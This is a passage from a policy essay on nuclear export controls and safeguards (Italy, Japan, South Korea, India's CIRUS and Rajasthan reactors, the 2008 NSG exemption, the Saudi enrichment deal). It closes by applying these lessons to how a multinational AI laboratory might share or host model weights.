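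Italy then tried to avoid ratifying the NPT. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA could apply only while it belonged to the treaty, so it asked for a waiver that would have given suppliers the inspections they wanted without ratification. The other governments refused. Italy formally ratified on 2 May 1975, and its prime minister, Aldo Moro, told the Italian ambassador in Tokyo that the countries supplying its uranium had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on ratification. Moro was explaining the decision to his own diplomat, which makes his statement more believable than a public one would be, since politicians often blame foreigners for unpopular decisions.

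In Japan, American officials first had to undo President Nixon's advice. He had told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato in January 1972 that Japan "might take its time" over the treaty, which would keep its potential enemies worried. Kissinger privately repeated the message. By 1974, Japanese opponents of the treaty were arguing that Washington did not really want Japan to join. American plans to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty, also suggested that joining made no difference to whether a country could buy reactors.

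The United States then demanded safeguards on all nuclear facilities in Egypt and Israel, and Ford and Kissinger assured Japan that they wanted it to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By early 1976 Japanese industry believed that future nuclear supplies depended on joining the treaty, partly because of the London suppliers' meeting of November 1975. Japan ratified on 8 June 1976. Because so many things influenced Japan's decision, the effect of supply is harder to isolate than in Italy's case.

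O'Mahoney credits the pressure with only some of the period's ratifications. He rejects earlier claims that Washington had won over the West German and Dutch parliaments, because both had approved the treaty before India's test. Italy and Japan had no weapons programmes to stop, but the suppliers gained inspection of all nuclear work in these two large industrial countries and a legal obstacle for any later government that wanted a bomb.

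### South Korea's reprocessing plant

South Korea had a nuclear weapons programme. President Park Chung Hee had been taking steps towards one since 1970, and by late 1973 his government had a $2 billion plan to acquire a nuclear weapons capability within ten years. The government wanted a power reactor and a research reactor from Canada, and a reprocessing plant from France.

Many scholars credit the United States with South Korea's ratification of the NPT in April 1975, because Senator Adlai Stevenson III had introduced a resolution in March to hold up an American loan for a Korean power reactor. O'Mahoney credits Canada instead, and the dates mostly support him. The Canadian cabinet made ratification a condition of its reactor sale on 19 December 1974, and the foreign minister told Seoul so on 6 January. South Korean ministers recommended accepting on 23 January. On 26 February a Canadian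 diplomat learned in confidence that President Park had decided to ratify.

One history dates Park's formal approval to 7 March, the day of Stevenson's resolution, so the margin is narrow. But the ministers made their recommendation in January, well before any American threat over the loan.

Ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not end South Korea's weapons programme. The country kept trying to buy a French reprocessing plant until January 1976, when it gave up under American pressure. The London guidelines would have allowed the sale, so diplomats stopped it by objecting to this particular contract. The weapons programme continued until December 1976. O'Mahoney cites a study that attributes its end to American threats and a lack of technical progress. These causes overlap, because American pressure had led to the loss of the plant, which was a large technical setback.

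Unlike India, South Korea gave way. It relied on American troops for its defence and on foreign suppliers for reactors it could not yet build, and it had no stock of plutonium.

### Does civil nuclear help lead to weapons?

Individual cases can mislead, so political scientists have also compared many countries over time. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) draws on more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation and finds that countries which received such help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they also faced a military threat. Training and reactors make a bomb look more achievable, and a government under threat may then try to build one.

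Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, studied a much smaller category that he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. It covers help with weapon design, transfers of weapons-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. At an event recorded by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), he singled out regional powers as providers of such help.

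If Kroenig has identified the main danger, suppliers should concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing, where the London guidelines asked only for "restraint". If Fuhrmann is right, they also need strict terms for ordinary reactor sales. CIRUS fits Fuhrmann's account better, since Canada supplied India with a research reactor and training but no reprocessing technology.

Neither comparison can fully settle whether civil nuclear help leads governments to seek weapons, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for that help. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the link more directly, arguing that nuclear power gives a country more technical skill but also attracts attention to any secret work and gives the government more to lose from sanctions. Miller does not treat the risk as negligible, and names Egypt, Saudi Arabia,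 Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as countries with nuclear energy plans in unstable regions.

### Threats that leave nothing to count

American sanctions look ineffective if we judge them by the programmes they stopped. They succeeded in only three of the 22 cases (about 14 per cent) in which a country had already begun work on a bomb, according to Fuhrmann's review of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

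Miller thinks this count misses most of the effect. His earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), combines a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with a new record of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He argues that leaders weigh the likely penalty before starting a weapons program. Those who depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection don't start one, so sanctions fall only on the governments that care least about them. This is a selection effect, because the policy itself determines which cases researchers can observe.

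Suppose 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb, and 14 of them depend heavily on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions deters those 14. The other six go ahead, and sanctions later stop one of them. The policy has stopped 15 programmes out of 20, or 75 per cent, but counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives one success in six, or 17 per cent.

The historical pattern is at least consistent with this. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports his finding that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Miller traces the drop to 1976, when Congress began to write penalties into law. He finds that from then on, the countries most dependent on the United States were the least likely to start a programme.

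In the same period, the London suppliers agreed on their guidelines and more countries joined the NPT. Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in the roundtable, found Miller's case for sanctions convincing but thought it was hard to separate the effects of sanctions from those of the suppliers' group. Fuhrmann wondered whether the NPT explained some of the change after 1976, although Miller's results hold up when Miller accounts for NPT membership.

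The link with dependence on the United States supports Miller's argument, because the London guidelines applied to buyers whether or not they needed American protection. The evidence is not conclusive, since many countries that relied on the United States for defence also bought reactors and fuel there, and could lose both the protection and the supplies. Any comparison that begins in 1976 also includes the period when the supply rules were weakest, as Stewart considers the suppliers' group incomplete until the 1990s.

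Supply threats have the same selection problem as sanctions. Canada never had to refuse Italy uranium, because Italy ratified the NPT. A study of refusals would leave out this case, one of the clearest examples of influence. O'Mahoney uses this problem to question another of Fuhrmann's results, that NPT members were on average no more likely than other countries to receive civil nuclear help. If the countries that most feared losing supplies joined the treaty to keep them, the average would not reflect that motive.

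This argument also calls for some caution, since anyone can claim that a threat prevented a programme when neither was observed. It is persuasive only where records show that a government changed course because of the threat, as they do for Italy and South Korea, or where the pattern across countries fits the theory better than it fits rival theories.

Deterrence also requires a government to believe that it will escape punishment if it complies, as Miller wrote in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS. He argues that the United States damaged that belief by keeping sanctions on Iraq after it had dismantled its weapons programmes, and by reimposing them on Iran in 2018 while Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement.

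### Centrifuges without imports

None of these studies establishes how long technology controls can work. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that they have largely stopped working for enrichment. The basic gas centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and he concludes that nearly every state could now build one without foreign help or any material on a control list. He bases this on the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries and on declassified American and British studies.

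He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his team also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools became good enough to make centrifuges. By that timeline, the obstacle that the suppliers' 1992 dual-use list was meant to preserve had mostly disappeared before they adopted it.

The centrifuge programmes that caused most alarm drew on foreign technology. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Pakistan began with stolen designs and bought much of its equipment abroad. A country able to build a centrifuge unaided may still save years by copying someone else's, so controls on designs and parts can delay a programme even if Kemp is right about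 what states could do alone.

Kemp's view leaves some room for export controls to work. He told MIT News that weak institutions had held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technical obstacles can make such weaknesses worse. Export rules should therefore work best against a government that cannot manage a large research project. They were poorly suited to stopping India, which had trained engineers and a long-established nuclear agency.

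Koch has also argued that supply controls frustrate and delay weapons programmes even when they do not end them. Her book includes international tolerance of such programmes among the factors that speed them up or slow them down. Her point about delay complements her emphasis on organisation, because a delay gives leaders more occasions to reconsider.

Kemp and Miller agree on more than their titles suggest. Most countries that learned to build centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never went on to build nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks they probably valued their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a bomb, and Miller gives a similar explanation for why so few governments have started weapons programmes since 1980.

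### The exemption of 2008

The full-scope condition of 1992 was meant to penalise states for as long as they kept uninspected nuclear programmes. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from it, 34 years after the test that had led to the group's creation. The United States had proposed the exemption so that it could carry out its nuclear agreement with India. Suppliers could now sell India reactors and fuel for plants under IAEA safeguards.

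India had agreed to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, place the civil plants under safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol. It had also promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing and not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It did not have to join the NPT, open its military plants to inspection or stop making plutonium for weapons.

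Supporters could point to an immediate gain in inspection. India's plan put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, counting those still under construction. Inspectors already had the right to inspect six of these, so the agreement added eight. Three decades of restricted trade had also failed to make India disarm or join the treaty, and there was little reason to expect that a fourth would succeed.

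Opponents thought the suppliers were conceding too much. Cirincione, then at the Carnegie Endowment, had objected in 2006 that about a third of India's reactors would stay closed to inspectors. He argued that imported fuel would supply the power stations and free Indian uranium for the military reactors. He estimated that India could increase its production from between six and ten new weapons a year to as many as 30.

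His mechanism is sound, but the higher figure depends on India deliberately expanding its production of weapons plutonium. At 8 kg per weapon, 30 weapons a year would need 240 kg of plutonium, about seven times what CIRUS and Dhruva could make together. India would have had to make the rest in its uninspected power reactors, burning some 240 tonnes of uranium a year. Extra uranium would have made this possible without closing power stations, but India does not appear to have expanded production on that scale. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put its arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and about 180 in 2025, an average increase of six or seven a year.

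The damage to the rule is harder to measure. China soon agreed to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, which did not accept full-scope safeguards either, and claimed that an agreement made before it joined the group covered them. Governments that had given up weapons could also see that India had kept its own and regained access to nuclear trade. But few governments would be encouraged to copy India, because regaining access took 34 years, longer than most leaders can plan for, and its choice had made nuclear power slower to develop and more expensive throughout that time.

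### Canadian uranium for India

After the exemption, Canada reached a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2010 and an arrangement for carrying it out in 2013. Both were in effect by 2015, when the mining company Cameco agreed to sell India more than seven million pounds of uranium over five years, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement between Canada and India*. That is about 3,200 tonnes, or 640 tonnes a year, compared with the roughly nine tonnes a year needed by the CIRUS reactor, which India had closed in 2010.

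Canadian material may go only to Indian plants under IAEA safeguards. The Commission licenses an export only if India gives an assurance of peaceful use. The Commission also says it will stop deliveries if India breaks its agreement with Canada or with the IAEA. These terms are far stronger than those for CIRUS.

The Commission calls Canada's arrangements with India equivalent to those with other countries. That is true for the Canadian uranium, but the comparison leaves out the rest of India's nuclear programme. In 1976 Canada made full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear activities, a condition of new contracts. India does not accept them, so Canada has gone back to facility-specific safeguards there, an approach it had abandoned because of India's 1974 test.

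Canada and India have remained interested in trade despite a severe diplomatic quarrel that began in 2023. In November 2025, Prime Ministers Mark Carney and Narendra Modi said they were discussing long-term uranium supplies.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group itself in May 2016, with American support, but the group admits members by consensus. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China insisted that a new member must first belong to the NPT, and the group did not admit India. The 2008 exemption lets India buy from the suppliers, but membership would also give it a vote on their rules, including any later proposal to exempt Pakistan.

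## Nuclear supply terms that were fixed before delivery

Canada supplied India with the CIRUS reactor in 1956 on a promise of peaceful use, but had no right to inspect it. In December 1963 Canada agreed to help India build a power reactor at Rajasthan, and it obtained inspection rights before it delivered anything. Homi Bhabha, who had negotiated the loose CIRUS fuel deal, signed for India. The two projects had the same buyer and supplier, so they offer a fairly good comparison between a bare promise and one that could be checked.

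### CIRUS and Rajasthan

India's promise about Rajasthan was worded almost the same as its promise about CIRUS. In the 1963 agreement, which appears in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974), India undertook to use the plutonium from Rajasthan "only for peaceful purposes". India could have argued, as it did over CIRUS, that this allowed a peaceful explosion, but it could not have taken the plutonium unnoticed.

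Canadian officials could enter any part of the station on request, take measurements, read its fuel records and question its staff. They could also follow the fuel anywhere else India used or stored it. A 1966 letter added the right to take samples and required India to report any significant change in the fuelling programme without delay. The reporting requirement matters because Canadian-type reactors can be refuelled while running. An operator who wants plutonium suited to weapons moves the fuel through quickly, and the fuelling records show the change.

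The inspections also covered everything that went through the station, whoever had supplied it. The first inventory, in September 1971, listed 45.7 tonnes of uranium, including 21.1 tonnes (46 per cent) from India. At CIRUS, Canada could ask only for a joint audit of the plutonium from its own fuel, and nobody could tell that plutonium apart from the rest.

India may have found these terms easier to accept because they were reciprocal. Indian officials had the same rights at Douglas Point, a sister reactor in Ontario.

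In June 1998, a few weeks after India's second round of tests, Canadian officials told the Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and International Trade that the IAEA was confident nobody had used the Rajasthan plant's fuel, or plutonium separated from it, in an explosive. They also said that inspections were continuing, 22 years after Canada had ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

The committee's chairman, Bill Graham, wanted the agency itself to confirm this. Neil Harms, the head of its Toronto office, had permission to discuss only technical matters and would not do so. He said that the agency used the same stringent methods everywhere, then read out a statement from its director general regretting the tests. Ralph Lysyshyn, the foreign ministry official, explained that the claim rested on the agency's practice of reporting missing material and other anomalies, and that it had not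 cited these reactors. The evidence is therefore second-hand and consists of an absence of reported problems. It is still far stronger than any evidence available for CIRUS, where no foreign inspector had seen the records.

### Why the inspections outlived the cooperation

In September 1971, under an agreement with Canada and India, the IAEA took over Canada's inspection rights for as long as the agency's own safeguards applied. When Canada withdrew in 1976, it took away its engineers, parts and fuel, but not the inspectors, who worked for the IAEA.

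The agreement ran for five years, until September 1976, and then continued automatically. Any of the three parties could end it on six months' notice, either at the end of the five years or at any time afterwards. India could therefore have lawfully removed the inspectors a few months after Canada left, but it never did.

One clause would have remained in force even if India had given notice to end the agreement. It covered nuclear material made during the first five years with heavy water that Canada delivered in the first six months, and all later generations of material made from it. If India had fueled another reactor with plutonium covered by the clause, the plutonium made there would also have come under inspection. But the clause did not cover what Rajasthan produced after those five years, so most of the protection depended on India's choice to let the agreement continue.

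India had practical reasons to keep allowing inspections at Rajasthan. The plant still needed heavy water, which the Soviet Union would sell only with safeguards. India signed a separate agreement with the IAEA for that water on 17 November 1977. Ending the inspections would also have alarmed the Americans, who were still supplying fuel for Tarapur.

Both agreements lasted a long time. The parties suspended safeguards under the Canadian agreement on 20 March 2015, according to the IAEA's *Texte d’un accord de garanties conclu entre l’Agence, le Canada et l’Inde* (2015), presumably because India had accepted a broader agreement for its civil plants by then. The Soviet agreement remained in operation until 30 June 2016, nearly 25 years after the Soviet Union dissolved, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 17 November 1977* (2017).

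The Rajasthan terms also had gaps. Either government could withdraw up to a kilogram of plutonium from inspection for research or processing. It could withdraw more if it put an equal quantity of other material under safeguards, so the same plutonium didn't have to stay under inspection. If India stored between 5 and 10 kg of plutonium away from the station, inspectors could make at most two routine visits a year. A government that had prepared its device in advance could have completed it between visits.

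### Why India did not need Rajasthan's plutonium

Kenneth Wagstaff of Canada's nuclear regulator gave the committee a simpler explanation for India's good behaviour. India had plenty of uninspected nuclear material, so breaking an agreement to get more would have made no sense.

India would probably have used plutonium from CIRUS in its 1974 test even if Rajasthan had had no inspectors. It probably already had a stock of separated plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor, when the Rajasthan 1 power reactor began running in 1972. CIRUS was also the better source. When one committee member suggested that a power reactor was among the last things a bomb-maker would choose, Wagstaff agreed that research reactors were more efficient for the purpose.

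India had two sources of plutonium and used the one that was both uninspected and more convenient. Either reason could explain the choice, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether inspection would have stopped India.

Pakistan is a somewhat better test. Its power reactor near Karachi had been under IAEA safeguards since 1969, and it had no uninspected reactor until the late 1990s. Lysyshyn reported the same confidence about that reactor's fuel, and inspections there also continued after Canada stopped cooperating. If Pakistan had wanted plutonium in the 1980s, it would have had to take it from a reactor under inspection, and it enriched uranium instead. But Pakistan also lacked a working reprocessing plant on the scale it had tried to buy from France, so inspection was only one reason plutonium was unattractive.

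### Sending used fuel back

Inspectors can report that plutonium has gone missing, but they cannot prevent a government from taking it. The Soviet Union went further than inspection with many of its customers. It supplied fuel for the power reactors it built in Eastern Europe and Finland, and took back the used rods, which contained the plutonium, after a few years of cooling. A later change of government or policy in the buyer's country could not affect rods that had already been returned.

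Finland's Loviisa power station sent its spent fuel to the Soviet Union, and then to Russia, until 1996. It stopped because Finland had passed a law requiring the country to keep its own nuclear waste.

The arrangement leaves a good deal of plutonium with the buyer at any given time, because used fuel is too hot and radioactive to ship at once. A large power reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, of which roughly 1 per cent is plutonium. If the fuel cools for five years before it leaves:

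20 tonnes × 0.01 × 5 years = 1 tonne of plutonium.

That is 125 times the IAEA's significant quantity, stored in a pool at the power station. Returning spent fuel works better for a small reactor with a short cooling time. If CIRUS had shipped its fuel back within a year of unloading it, India would have had about 9 kg of plutonium awaiting return at any time, and could not have built up the stock it held by 1972. But the return term would have had to cover every fuel rod in the reactor, because India could have loaded its own fuel if the term applied only to Canadian fuel.

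A supplier can also give up a term it has already secured. Under the Soviet Union's 1988 agreement to build the Kudankulam reactors, India was to return the used fuel to the Soviet Union. The 1998 supplement that revived the sale let India keep and reprocess it.

### Sealed enrichment equipment

A country that buys an enrichment plant usually acquires both a supply of enriched uranium and the knowledge to build another plant. Suppliers try to provide the uranium without the knowledge through a "black box" arrangement. The supplier makes the centrifuges at home, delivers them closed, and installs and repairs them with its own staff. The buyer feeds in uranium gas and collects the product without seeing how the machines work. Since 2011, the suppliers' guidelines have asked for terms that prevent a buyer from copying the plant.

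Plants in New Mexico and southern France use centrifuges designed by URENCO, the British, Dutch and German company, on roughly these terms. They are weak evidence that the terms work, because the United States and France had nuclear weapons and enrichment programmes long before they bought the machines, and so had little reason to steal the centrifuge design to make a bomb.

Saudi Arabia would be a harder test. Its nuclear agreement with the United States, signed in July 2026, could lead to enrichment on Saudi soil, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites reports that a black box would protect the American technology. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner (2026) warns that Saudi Arabia could nationalise an enrichment plant, as it did the Arabian-American Oil Company in 1980. The article also warns that Saudi scientists working there without strict limits could learn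 enough to build a secret plant, as A. Q. Khan learned centrifuge technology in the Netherlands.

A seal offers some protection against copying, but it would not have stopped Khan, because he worked on the supplier's side, where people had to handle the designs to make the machines.

It offers very little protection against seizure. A government can use a centrifuge without understanding it, and a good centrifuge can run for years without repair. A government that took over the plant would also inherit most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium. The think tank FDD (2026) makes this point about uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and the arithmetic supports it. Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. Making one kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units, if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

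| Stage reached | Units used so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 137 | 71% |
| 20 per cent | 174 | 90% |
| 90 per cent | 193 | 100% |

The government would still have to rearrange the machines or pass the uranium through them repeatedly, and inspectors would probably notice, but it could do either without opening the box.

### Taking the goods back after a test

Since 1978, American law has required new nuclear agreements to let the United States reclaim its goods if the buyer explodes a nuclear device. The U.S.-India agreement, which took effect in 2008, includes such a right and also applies it to plutonium made with the goods.

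Using the right of return would be slow and expensive. The two governments must first consult, consider whether a changed security environment led to the decision that caused the break, and give special weight to keeping India's reactors running. The United States would then have to pay a fair market price for whatever it removed.

No supplier appears to have reclaimed a reactor after a test, and it is hard to see how one could, because a reactor that has been running is radioactive and weighs thousands of tonnes. A supplier could more easily take back fuel or heavy water, if the buyer cooperated. At CIRUS, removing the 21 short tons of American heavy water that the US government had authorised would have stopped the reactor for a while. But India had been making its own heavy water at Nangal, in Punjab, since 1962, at up to about 14 tonnes a year, so it could have refilled CIRUS in a year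 or two. It would also have kept the plutonium it had already separated.

Inspectors finished removing highly enriched uranium from Iraq in 1994. They could do so because Iraq had lost a war and the UN Security Council had ordered it to comply, conditions that a supply contract cannot create.

A right of return still has some legal use. In the Tarapur dispute, India argued that an American cutoff would itself break the agreement. A buyer that has accepted a right of return cannot easily make that argument against a supplier that exercises it, and would clearly breach the agreement by refusing to hand over the goods.

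### Promises not to enrich or reprocess

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Like India's promise at CIRUS, this one relies on the buyer's word, but it is much easier to check because it bans a type of plant, whatever the government intends to use it for. India opened its reprocessing plant at Trombay, near CIRUS, in the mid-1960s. If India had made the Emirati promise, it would have been in breach about ten years before its 1974 test.

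The Emirates have since built four power reactors, which run on imported fuel, and nobody has accused them of breaking the promise. They gave up fairly little by making it, because they had no enrichment industry and, as Menton (2026) points out in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, most countries find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. Their compliance so far is weak evidence of what would happen if they came to want an enrichment plant.

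According to Menton, the Emirates may seek to revise the promise if the United States gives a neighbour easier terms. That probably helped the Emirates to sign first, since they could expect not to end up worse off than their rivals. But it also makes the promise depend partly on what the United States later agrees with other governments.

American officials call this kind of agreement the "gold standard". By Menton's count, only two of the 26 nuclear cooperation agreements the United States has in place meet it, those with the Emirates and Taiwan.

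Under its agreement with the United States, Saudi Arabia may not reprocess used fuel without American approval, according to FDD, but it has not renounced enrichment. A two-year joint study would first examine whether to transfer enrichment technology, potentially allowing enrichment up to 5 per cent. A second study would consider going up to 20 per cent. The United States has not committed to supplying anything, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country without a reactor. For now, the United States keeps a veto over enrichment that uses its goods.

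Inspection is also weaker than usual. Saudi Arabia already has full-scope safeguards, but the agreement does not require the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. The two governments instead negotiated a bilateral arrangement that the IAEA would carry out. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, explains that inspectors could visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already on the site, but only at places where the two countries cooperate. If Saudi Arabia later built a plant with another supplier's help, it could keep that plant outside these extra inspections. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has called the provisions satisfactory.

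Supporters reply that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to China or Russia, which ask for less. That threat is real for reactor sales, since Saudi Arabia has sought bids from Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean companies for its first two reactors. It is less convincing for enrichment. Menton notes that neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to customers, so the United States may have offered something its competitors were not selling.

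In early December 2026 the agreement was still before Congress. The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* reported that it would take effect after 14 December unless both houses voted to stop it, and that President Trump could veto their decision. Trump has also said he will not finalise the deal unless Saudi Arabia normalises relations with Israel, which the text does not require. The Democrats won both houses in November, and *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, says the new Congress could make the agreement difficult to carry out even after it takes effect.

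### What enforces each term

A supplier can rely on the buyer's word, on an inspector, on the buyer's continued need for supplies, or on keeping the dangerous item in its own hands. Some of the terms rest on more than one of these:

| Term | Case | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of peaceful use | CIRUS, 1956 | The buyer's word |
| Inspection of a named plant | Rajasthan, from 1971 | An inspector |
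| Return of goods after a test | US agreement with India, 2008 | The buyer's word, since the buyer holds the goods |
| No enrichment or reprocessing | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | The buyer's word, an inspector, and the need for imported fuel |
| Return of used fuel | Loviisa, until 1996 | The need for new fuel until the rods leave, then physical possession |
| Sealed centrifuges | URENCO machines in the United States and France | The supplier's possession of the designs |

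A buyer's dependence on its supplier is strong at first and tends to fade. India needed Canadian engineers for Rajasthan 1 but finished Rajasthan 2 without them. A supplier can also use up its leverage, as Canada did when it stopped deliveries and had nothing left to withhold. Dependence lasts longest when the buyer regularly needs something it cannot make, such as enriched fuel. A supplier that sends new fuel only after the old fuel comes back can lose no more than the fuel in the reactor and the cooling pool.

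IAEA inspections continued despite the dispute between Canada and India because the agency was not involved in it. But inspectors can work only while the host government lets them in. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and then reprocessed fuel they had been monitoring.

Keeping physical possession requires the least from the buyer, but it protects only what the supplier has kept or taken back. Canada could have insisted that India return used fuel from CIRUS, but it could not have recovered what it taught the Indian staff who ran the reactor, or the power-reactor designs it gave India free of charge. URENCO's sealed machines are meant to avoid this problem by withholding the knowledge from the buyer.

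## What a joint AI laboratory could fix before it shares its models

Governments that build AI models together would have to choose, as nuclear suppliers did, between handing over the product and keeping it. A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a request. The laboratory could give each member a copy of the weights to run on its own computers. Or it could offer hosted access, running the model itself and answering requests that members send over a network.

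### What the proposals say about access and exit

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early plan, and one of the strictest, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development and distribute the benefits of the consortium's work.

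Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most concrete of the later plans. It ends with a draft treaty in plain English, although its author regards it as work in progress. The proposed laboratory would try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight would hold 15 per cent between them.

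If the technology allows, Forethought would have the laboratory encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that nobody could use the weights unless six founders agreed. Countries outside the project could buy hosted access if they stopped training frontier models, the most capable of their time. Members could also vote to release a model's weights. But the draft treaty has no clause on withdrawal, so it does not say whether a founder that left would have to return its part of the weights, give up its shares or keep obeying the limits on its own AI work.

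*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European AI laboratory. EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would found it, and it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. At first the laboratory would publish its models' weights. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved companies, and it would offer only hosted access to the most dangerous models. Members could suspend or expel a government for passing on technology without permission. The membership rules do not cover what a government may keep after it leaves or is expelled.

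*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of countries that have AI talent and computers but cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. It leaves the founders to choose between licensing, hosting and open release, and assumes licensing as an illustration. It promises members guaranteed access and stronger armed forces, but does not discuss members leaving.

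Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an American-led allied project that could either host its models centrally or send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each member country, with international inspectors watching for unauthorised copies. Allies could withdraw at any time, which Belfield counts as part of their influence over the US government.

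### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Belfield compares licensed model weights with the low-enriched uranium that a central plant sends to power stations under inspection. The comparison works for delivery but not for what happens afterwards, because India's Tarapur power station needed regular deliveries of fuel, whereas a copied model runs for as long as its owner has computers and electricity.

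Inspectors also cannot count copies the way they count fuel rods, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could confirm that a licensed company still had its copy, but not that it was the only copy.

Nuclear suppliers closed India's loophole for peaceful explosions by banning nuclear explosives whatever their purpose. A similar ban on dangerous AI models would not work, because a model that summarises medical records may also be able to sort drone footage for an air force. A laboratory that refused to share anything with a military use would have very little to share.

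Critics can also point to how widely countries would use the technology. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the international satellite organisation Intelsat is a better model than the wartime Manhattan Project because AGI would be a general-purpose technology with mainly commercial uses. Abecassis and colleagues similarly contrast AI with nuclear technology, arguing that exclusion from AI would do more damage because AI may underpin much of a country's economy. India could live with a power reactor that started six years late, but a country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on a hosted model could lose access to it within minutes. This gives the laboratory more power than any nuclear supplier had, but it also gives governments a stronger reason not to depend on the laboratory.

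A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a project with many governments would find it hard, perhaps impossible, to keep its technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. A. Q. Khan's theft from URENCO, which had only three governments behind it, supports the worry. Hosted access leaves fewer places from which the weights could be stolen, but the staff would still learn how to build a model.

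The nuclear comparison works much better for computer chips. Training a frontier model takes a large, visible building full of specialised chips. Belfield notes that only one to three companies control many steps in making these chips, whereas each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore control chip exports more tightly than the nuclear suppliers controlled inverters. Belfield accepts that his plans would be much less useful if extra computing stopped improving models, if better methods greatly reduced the computing required, or if developers could easily train across scattered sites.

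### How much a cutoff would cost

A laboratory that hosts its models can also withhold new ones from a former member, but this matters only if the new models are better than those the former member can download. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and seven points.

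The conversion from points to months is uncertain. OpenAI took eight and a half months, from August 2025 to April 2026, to gain about eight points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The scores also have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but Epoch AI gives it a range from 148 to 159. The top of that range would put it almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model that OpenAI released the same week.

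The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily see in advance. On a furniture-assembly test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was about seven months.

The difference between public and private tests suggests that developers of open models partly train for the public ones, so the longer lag on private tests is probably the better guide for a government with an unusual task. But some private tests are not fully private, and the companies that host open models for testers may run them badly, which would exaggerate the lag. The 17-test analysis also counts only the gaps that open models have already closed, so it cannot show how long they will take to match today's best closed model.

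If the laboratory cut off a member, the member could switch to the best open model. Its loss would then be roughly the open models' lag behind the frontier minus the laboratory's own lag:

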